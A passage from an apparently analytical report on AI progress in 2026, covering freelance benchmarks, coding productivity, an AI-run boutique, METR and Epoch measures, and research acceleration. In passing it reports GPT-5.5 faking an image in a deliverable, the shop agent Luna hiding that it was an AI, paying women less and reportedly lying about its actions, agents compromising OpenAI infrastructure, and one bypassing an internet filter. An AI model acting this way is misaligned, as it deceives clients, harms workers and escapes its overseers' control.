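A better setup explains some of the increase. By July, each agent had a desktop computer with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the project reached its spending limit. That limit was $50 for most models but $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. An agent that spent the full $150 would save a client little on the median project.

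Success at unfamiliar games is a poor predictor of success in paid work. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on such games, at least with a favourable harness, but Fable 5.2 completes twice as many freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra.

Human evaluators are still necessary. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for older AI models matched the human one. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the only way to catch this was to open the 3D model.

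The human judges in the original study agreed 94.4% of the time, but two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of the work would still agree about 95% of the time, because both would fail nearly everything. Agreement rates will be more informative now that the best model passes 41%.

The index also doesn't measure how often a second freelancer would succeed with the same brief. The human standard is set at 100% because a professional completed every project. Another professional who couldn't ask the client any questions would surely fail some of them. So 41.3% understates how close the best model is to a typical freelancer, although we can't say by how much.

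The choice of projects has the opposite effect. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to clients or working on a team, and work whose results take months to appear. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that tasks in this and similar tests are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate whole professions. Even a score of 100% wouldn't be enough to meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which covers most economically valuable work.

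### Programmers who use AI

Companies have adopted AI most eagerly in programming, so if AI has large effects on any work, they should appear there. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

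Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times. Not all of this came from AI, because other things at the company changed too. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output with the same person's output before using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. In simplified form, their main model is

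$$\log(\text{output}) = \text{developer} + \text{month} + 0.11\,A + 0.025 \log(1 + C)$$

where the first two terms allow for differences between people and between months. $A$ is 1 if the developer uses AI that month and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is the number of lines AI has written for that developer so far. Starting to use AI adds 0.11, which is a gain of about 12%. By April 2026 the last term added about 0.27, bringing the total to 0.38. Since $e^{0.38} \approx 1.46$, developers produced about 1.46 times as much as they would have without AI.

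The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and more productive developers may use AI more. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. However, He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The formula also implies diminishing returns to experience, since each doubling of $C$ adds only about 1.7% to output.

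The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. But the gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. New projects may suit AI better because their history and conventions fit more easily into a context window.

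Human review did not keep up with the increase in code. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, but the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which is reassuring, but code that is hard to maintain can stay in place for years.

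By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. If AI could do a developer's whole job, output should have risen to far more than 1.46 times its earlier level, since the company could have run as many AI developers as it could afford. Producing 1.46 times as much in the same hours means each change takes about two thirds as long. Developers presumably spend that time deciding what to build, explaining it, and checking the result.

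He and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound for the industry, because the company set no limit on AI spending and encouraged experiments. They cite earlier trials in which developers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56% faster with AI, and one in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with it. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of this research, finds that less rigorous reporting methods tend to give a more positive picture of productivity.

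In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. At the top of that range, developers did more than twice as much coding for each release. Some of the extra code may be of little value, or testing and approval may be holding it up. Downloads may also have lagged because people have only so much use for new software, a limit that would apply to better programmers of any kind, human or AI.

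### Success once and success every time

Employees can usually repeat a task they have done well, but a model may not be able to, and an average score can hide this. A model that passes 41% of freelance projects might succeed every time on the same 41%, or it might have a 41% chance on each. In the first case, a client could safely give it the right kinds of project, but in the second, someone would have to check all its work. Running the same projects several times would show which is true, but the published score is only a single pass rate.

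A model that usually succeeds at a single task can still be unlikely to complete a job that requires many successes in a row. If a model has an 80% chance of doing a daily task correctly and the days are independent, it has only about an 11% chance of getting through ten days without a failure.

Longer tasks raise the same problem. The philosopher Toby Ord, cited by Margondai and colleagues, found that results on programming tasks fit a simple model in which an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every hour of work. If $h$ is the length of task it completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

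$$p(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

Suppose $h$ is ten hours. For an 80% chance of success, the task can be at most 3.2 hours long. For 99%, which is still too low for many unsupervised jobs, the limit is about nine minutes.

Success rates on the Remote Labor Index don't fall as projects take people longer, so this model doesn't describe all work. AI systems fail at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finish in minutes some that take people a long time. The type of work seems to matter more than its length, at least for projects with a clear brief.

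OpenAI's research gives a more direct measure of how much supervision agents need. In September 2026 the company said it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security reported that in tasks lasting four to eight hours, over half of the successful attempts needed human intervention. That figure excludes failed attempts, so the agents succeeded without intervention in fewer than half of all attempts.

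Agents are unreliable partly because they often fail to detect their own mistakes. The Center for AI Safety found that they tend to overrate their work, which is why adding a critic helped. A person who sees that a drawing looks wrong can fix it or ask for help, but an agent that misses the error will deliver the drawing as it is.

Margondai and colleagues also describe Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation in which models run a vending-machine business over a long period. Results varied greatly between runs, and every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a cycle of errors and never recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to the context window filling up, so a larger window might not have prevented them.

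### A shop run by an AI

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, who created Vending-Bench, also run Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, traces this work to a vending machine at Anthropic's office. In April 2026 the start-up opened Andon Market, a boutique run by an agent called Luna.

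SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model, and could spend up to $100,000 to make a profit. Luna designed the logo, interviewed and hired two people, and chose the stock, which includes books, candles and games. Petersson said he and his colleagues signed the lease and helped with permits. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

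The shop has reportedly lost about $62,000 in four months. According to a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, the rent is $7,500 a month, and Luna calculated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. That comes to about $61,000 over four months, so the reported loss is roughly what it would be with no sales. The shop probably did sell something, since the loss may include setting up the shop and Luna's estimate may have been too low, but sales evidently covered very little of the costs.

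Luna's individual mistakes are more informative than the loss, which is weak evidence about AI because new shops often lose money and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. The founders told reporters at the start that they didn't expect to make much money. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to promote the start-up.

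Several of Luna's mistakes were failures of judgement. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then offered them for sale. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reports that Luna repeatedly ordered candles and paid female employees less. Luna also didn't always tell job applicants that it was an AI, and one applicant thought its camera was off.

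Andon Labs saw similar errors at a café in Stockholm that another agent, Mona, ran. In the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in an oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Most people would avoid these mistakes even if they had never run a café.

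Other failures look more like memory failures. Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day, though it persuaded an employee to come in at the last minute. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that when an employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written and needed a reminder. A saved note would have been enough here if the system had shown it to Luna at the right time.

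Some problems probably came from Luna's tools. Luna couldn't reproduce its own smiley-face logo consistently, which is a common weakness of image generators. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, attributes an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan to system errors. It also says Luna lied about what it had done in the shop, but that could have been a failure of memory if Luna had no good record of its actions.

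Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, adds that people reviewed and carried out the dismissal, and that agents have difficulty acting without a direct prompt. This difficulty could come from the model or the harness. A human manager would notice an employee's repeated lateness without being asked, but an agent can't notice anything until its harness runs it.

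Better software could fix many memory and tool failures without a better model. The errors of judgement are stronger evidence that the model itself fell short, but they are evidence about that model only, and much stronger models have appeared since. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders expect models to improve a lot. Giving a newer model the same shop and software would show which failures disappear.

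### Altman's prediction of novel insights

Altman predicted that AI would probably produce novel insights in 2026. He didn't name a field or say the systems would work alone, so a few confirmed discoveries would make him right.

New results are easiest to check in mathematics, because a correct proof of an open problem is new by definition. FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 unsolved problems named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved two (about 3%). That is a low rate for a test, but most professional mathematicians would probably solve none of these problems in a comparable time. The result suggests that models can sometimes find new mathematics, but not yet reliably.

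OpenAI made a much larger claim on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hasn't made public. They include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with prime numbers, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to TNW, OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

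A Lean proof is very strong evidence that a theorem follows from the stated assumptions. It doesn't guarantee that the formal statement means what its title suggests, or that the theorem is interesting, and mathematicians need time to judge both. We can't calculate a success rate from the number 722, because it leaves out failed attempts. The two Erdős solutions are a smaller achievement, but we know how many problems were in the set.

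A result in biology is more disputed. On 23 September, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, Claude may still have contributed something useful, but the central insight may have been in its prompt. Settling this would require comparing what the researchers gave Claude with its output.

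Altman's prediction seems to have come true in mathematics, though probably not yet enough to impress someone waiting for AI to do science alone. Solving a stated problem is only part of research. A researcher also has to choose a question, decide which evidence would answer it, notice when an experiment has gone wrong, and judge whether the answer matters.

Kirgis and colleagues tested more of this process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

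Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had spent months on their own answers, which might have made them stricter. Stronger models have also appeared since July. Still, the experiment found a gap between carrying out research and producing research that experts accept. The freelance projects show a similar gap, since an agent can do every visible step of a job and still deliver work that no client wants.

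### Missing ability or slow adoption

Weak economic effects could mean that AI lacks ability or that firms are slow to adopt it. The computers that firms bought from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only after the firms had reorganised work and trained staff, as He and colleagues point out.

The effects are stronger in small freelance jobs. Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, according to Huxiu. The number of entry-level projects on the platform fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the market as a whole. The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200, so models are improving on the same kind of work that is disappearing. Adoption is unusually fast here because a client can replace a freelancer just by not posting a job.

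This doesn't prove that AI did the missing work, since demand can fall for other reasons. In PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, a survey of digital freelancers, 45% had more work than a year earlier and 15% had less. More than a third said clients had asked them to fix or finish AI-produced work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours, though both companies benefit from that conclusion.

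To separate ability from adoption, we can look first at places where adoption is easy. The company that He and colleagues studied had willing managers and unlimited access to the tools, yet the study's main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times rather than ten times. This suggests something besides reluctance limited the gain, but it doesn't prove that the models lacked ability, because the company still had a review process designed for people.

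New companies would be a better test because they have no old processes to change. If AI can already do most office work, some of them should match established competitors with a small fraction of the staff. If they hire about as many people for the same output, the more likely explanation is that AI can't do most of that work.

The timing of the gains can also help show whether a firm is limited by its model's ability or by adoption. If ability is the limit, output should jump soon after the firm switches to a better model. If adoption is the limit, output should rise gradually as people learn to use the tools, even when the model stays the same. He and colleagues tried to separate these effects but couldn't, because new models arrived while developers were rapidly increasing their use of AI. When they tested an invented release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect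 as the real ones.

A simpler approach would be to record why people step in during an agent's work. If they are correcting errors, the agent lacks ability or reliability, but if they are signing forms or approving work that needs no changes, the rules are the obstacle. Help Net Security's figure for OpenAI's research tasks counts interventions of every kind. Sorting them by cause would take a few hours and make the figure much more useful.

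## Whether the pace of progress shows a break

If takeoff has started, as Altman claims, AI's own work should be speeding up progress. Researchers track the pace mainly with an index that combines many benchmarks and a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete.

### Points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor guide to the pace of progress, because scores hardly move while the test is too hard and stop moving once models can do nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In simplified form, a model with ability $C$ taking a test of difficulty $D$ gets

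$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

where $\alpha$ is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $D$ is 150 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 scores 50%, one with 164 scores 80%, and one with 178 scores 94%. Ability rises by the same amount each time, but the second step adds less than half as much to the test score. Harder tests then take over the job of telling models apart. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

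Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. An earlier Epoch estimate was about 15. Models that don't reason at length gained 6 points a year. GPT-6 Astra was on the trend for best scores. It scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points more than GPT-5 had scored 13 months before, which is about 16 points a year. Recent scores are uncertain by roughly 3 points either way, and if Astra's true score were 164, the rate would be 13.

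The top score has since reached 173. If the model with that score came out in November, the rate since GPT-5 is 17 or 18 points a year, which is slightly faster than the old trend but too close to it to call a break.

Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, more than a year before Altman's essay, and notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. People developed these training methods, and a new method can speed up progress even if AI does nothing to speed up AI research.

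### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures ability in units of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and reasoning tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the results. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

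$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains, and is always much shorter. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives $h/4^{1/\beta}$, or a quarter of the 50% horizon when $\beta$ is 1. Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about four.

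A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, and it may finish the others in minutes. So the horizon doesn't mean the model can work alone for 16 hours.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet one hour, GPT-5 about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 over five hours. A correction in March lowered the newest figures by up to a fifth. The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on where the trend starts.

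| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The shrinking doubling times in this table are not enough to show a takeoff, although a takeoff would produce them. The last row relies on few models, and METR's older set of tasks gives a doubling time of 109 days for the same period. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, so it has not kept shrinking.

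Part of the speed-up may also come from measuring progress by how long tasks take people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared these times with how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. A slight improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes far more improvement, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this range in 2024 and early 2025, when the trend seemed to steepen. This can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch's index also sped up in 2024 and doesn't use human completion times.

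*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January update, gives another reason to expect the fast pace to be temporary. It estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their computation, but once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as total computation.

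### Why the horizon is now hard to measure

METR needs tasks that the best models fail, and it has been running out of them. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the rest use estimated times. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over twelve, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set.

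ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the uncertainty in human completion times matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate, but an error that grows with task length does. The doubling time could therefore be wrong if, for example, METR's harder tasks had more skilled human testers, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

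On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both weaknesses matter for a takeoff because an AI that improves AI has to decide which experiments are worth running.

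The same progress also has a different shape on each of the two measures. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that about five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, so linear growth on the index corresponds to exponential growth in task length. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. A higher score usually means a better model, but there may be no answer to whether progress is "really" linear or exponential. A sudden bend on several unrelated scales at once is better evidence of a break in the pace of progress than the shape of the curve on any one scale.

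### The same agents on real research

Naam mainly objects that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. He uses records from inside two AI companies to estimate 80% horizons on real research tasks. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons projected from Epoch's index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR had expected some gap, because its human times come from people new to the code, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. The gap Naam finds is more than tenfold, and he says it is widening.

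OpenAI's own figures look more encouraging. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These figures can be reconciled with Naam's by fitting METR's formula to them, with three and six hours as the typical task lengths. The 50% horizon then rises from about 54 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes, doubling every five months, which is not much slower than on METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. This 80% estimate is rough because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data, but it is close to Naam's 16 minutes. Agents seem to be getting much better at sometimes completing long tasks, but only slightly better at reliably completing short ones. Full automation therefore looks near if the 50%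 trend is extrapolated and distant if the 80% trend is.

OpenAI's researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

### Steady gains that look like jumps

Suppose a task has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. This is an illustration and not a measurement. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task with probability

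$$0.90^{50} \approx 0.5\%$$

and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it with probability

$$0.99^{50} \approx 60.5\%$$

If a task takes 50 steps and any error causes it to fail, small improvements in reliability can greatly increase the completion rate. If developers halved the error rate per step every few months, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, the completion rate would rise from 0.5% to 8%, 28% and 53%. Someone who saw only the completion rates would think the model had acquired a new ability, even though its error rate had fallen steadily. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that real agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

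Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether AI progress shows a break. That year, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and appear in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of the examples came from all-or-nothing scoring. When they gave partial credit, performance often rose smoothly. Others have since found tasks on which models do no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text passes some threshold. This happens even with smoother scoring, so the scoring method doesn't explain every case.

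An all-or-nothing score may also be the right one. A client has no use for a program with 49 correct steps out of 50, and a rise in the score from 0.5% to 60.5% could have a sudden economic effect even though its cause was gradual. The smooth curve underneath is more useful for judging whether the process of improvement has changed.

The size of GPT-6 Astra's improvement over its predecessor depends on the measure. It scored eight times as high on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the same harness, but gained only about 6 points on Epoch's index. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found a gain of 6 points on the newer version of its own index, but OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that the two models performed about equally on the previous version.

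At least one other measure did jump. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests how long a task models can do without writing out any reasoning. The researchers had predicted a horizon of over 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, years ahead of their prediction. The estimate is imprecise because Astra does so well on their tasks. Astra does seem to be doing something new, at least in how much it can work out before it writes anything.

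The combined revenue of AI companies can also grow faster without any one company speeding up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. OpenAI had been growing steadily at three to four times a year and Anthropic at ten, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger share of the total.

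### A loop with a threshold

Altman's event horizon can be given a precise meaning. Let $f$ be the amount of further progress that each unit of progress causes by making AI better at AI research. One unit from human researchers then leads to $f$ more units, those lead to $f^2$ more, and so on:

$$1 + f + f^2 + f^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - f} \qquad (0 \le f < 1)$$

If $f$ is 0.5, human work that would have produced one unit of progress produces two. If $f$ is 0.9, it produces ten. Progress is much faster in the second case, but it still depends on people and would fade if they stopped contributing. An event horizon would need $f$ to be at least 1, so that every round is at least as large as the last and the total grows without limit.

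The early rounds are hard to tell apart when $f$ is just below or just above the threshold. After five rounds the total is 4.1 with $f = 0.9$ and 6.1 with $f = 1.1$, a difference that noise in an index might easily hide. With $f = 1.1$ the total passes 100 in the 26th round, but it can never pass 10 with $f = 0.9$.

The model leaves out a lot, including the supply of chips. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, so thousands of extra AI workers might just wait longer for the same machines. The model also treats $f$ as fixed, although $f$ could rise as AI takes over more kinds of work or fall as the easier ideas run out. It doesn't include time either, and if each round took ten years, even an $f$ of 1.1 would not produce dramatic change for a long time.

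Work that AI can't speed up is a further limit. In a post of his own, Kwa considers the case where other work is a strict bottleneck on coding. In general, if a share $s$ of the work stays at its old speed and AI does the rest $k$ times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1 - s)/k}$$

If $s$ is one half, coding ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double its speed. OpenAI's figures suggest that $s$ is still large. Its agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but at only 35% of tasks that involve launching them and 25% of tasks that involve writing code to run finished models.

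### How much AI adds to AI research

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The 26% figure is not an estimate of $f$. It counts work done under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People might have done some of that work nearly as fast without Claude, which would reduce Claude's effect on progress, but Claude also helps with much of the other 74%, which would increase it.

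OpenAI's measures of activity have the same problem. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the supply of computing power had also grown substantially. Agents can also spend more time working without producing proportionally more science.

The company-wide pace is closer to what the loop predicts. If all the acceleration came from AI, a doubled pace would correspond to $f = 0.5$. Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version called it plausible that the overall effect exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators.

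METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to its staff and to unreleased models' scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of Epoch's index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and that its overall range for the speedup, allowing for more kinds of error, is 1.3 to 3 times.

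In the model, $f$ is the share of progress that comes from the loop, and we can estimate it roughly from these figures. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI accounts for 0.8 of the current 2, so $f$ would be about 0.4. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the current pace gives values from about 0.2 to 0.5. These values are well below 1, but they assume that AI contributed nothing before October 2025 and that the loop has had time to run its course, and both assumptions probably make $f$ look too low. $f$ could also rise, since METR saw no major obstacle to further gains over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion.

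Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR's independence because it relies on Anthropic's cooperation. METR warns that the index covers easily verified tasks and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. It gives very little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as productive.

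Whether progress has accelerated depends partly on which models one includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Naam thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which is easier than advancing the frontier. Epoch's scores partly support this. The score of Anthropic's best model rose about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and 22 a year from then until June 2026, when it was 6.6 points higher than the earlier rate would have produced. Anthropic was 3 points behind GPT-5 in September 2025, so catching up could explain nearly half of those 6.6 points. Each score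 has an error of 3 points, so this share is only a rough estimate.

He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This may be compatible with METR's finding about training computation, because companies spend far more on experiments than on final training runs. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) suspect that benchmark curves can't settle whether the recent acceleration is a change in kind or a result of larger budgets. They are probably right, because a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research can produce the same curve as a larger budget. The two causes also partly overlap, since money from AI products pays for research. To separate them, a company could give similar research teams the same chips and vary only how good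 a model each team may use.

### Whether anyone can still stop

A value of $f$ above 1 would describe what happens if nobody intervenes. People would still own the chips and pay for the electricity, so crossing the threshold would not by itself make AI's course irreversible.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their AI training in 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models for release, and added restrictions in August after tests of Astra. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause, covering training, evaluation and tool use for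 its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

These pauses are good evidence that a single company can stop its own systems even when stopping is expensive, but they were short. OpenAI released Astra in September, and by early December thezvi's *AI #197* called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model.

The argument from competition is that one company's pause hardly slows the field, and Epoch's scores support it. In July 2026 Anthropic's best public model scored 162.5 and OpenAI's newest scored 161.1. At 14 points a year, that lead amounts to about five weeks of progress, and it is within the margin of error. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, was 5 points behind the leader, or a little over four months. If Anthropic had stopped for a year, it would have lost its lead almost at once, and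 the frontier would have advanced nearly as fast without it. Some of what has happened is also irreversible, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies of an open model.

Anthropic's own conduct fits this argument. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down in September, in the same weeks that METR was finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the redactions partly because the details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His reasoning is sensible if rivals won't stop, but the redactions also make it harder for the public to judge whether those rivals should stop.

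Still, competition is a much weaker barrier than a black hole, because AI companies could all slow down if they trusted one another to do the same or if governments made them. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi is deeply pessimistic about the pace of AI but still treats collective action by companies or governments as possible.

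Any agreement would need a measure of progress that outsiders could check. OpenAI has suggested measuring how well its models predict text after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. That measure is hard to inflate by training models for benchmarks, but it would not capture improvements from reinforcement learning and better harnesses, which have produced much of the progress since 2024.

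## Surveys, forecasts and public declarations

Few people can check these measurements, so the public debate depends heavily on how company leaders and experts interpret them. In September 2026, senior figures at OpenAI and Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and several well-known researchers disagreed.

### What Brockman, Huang and Altman said

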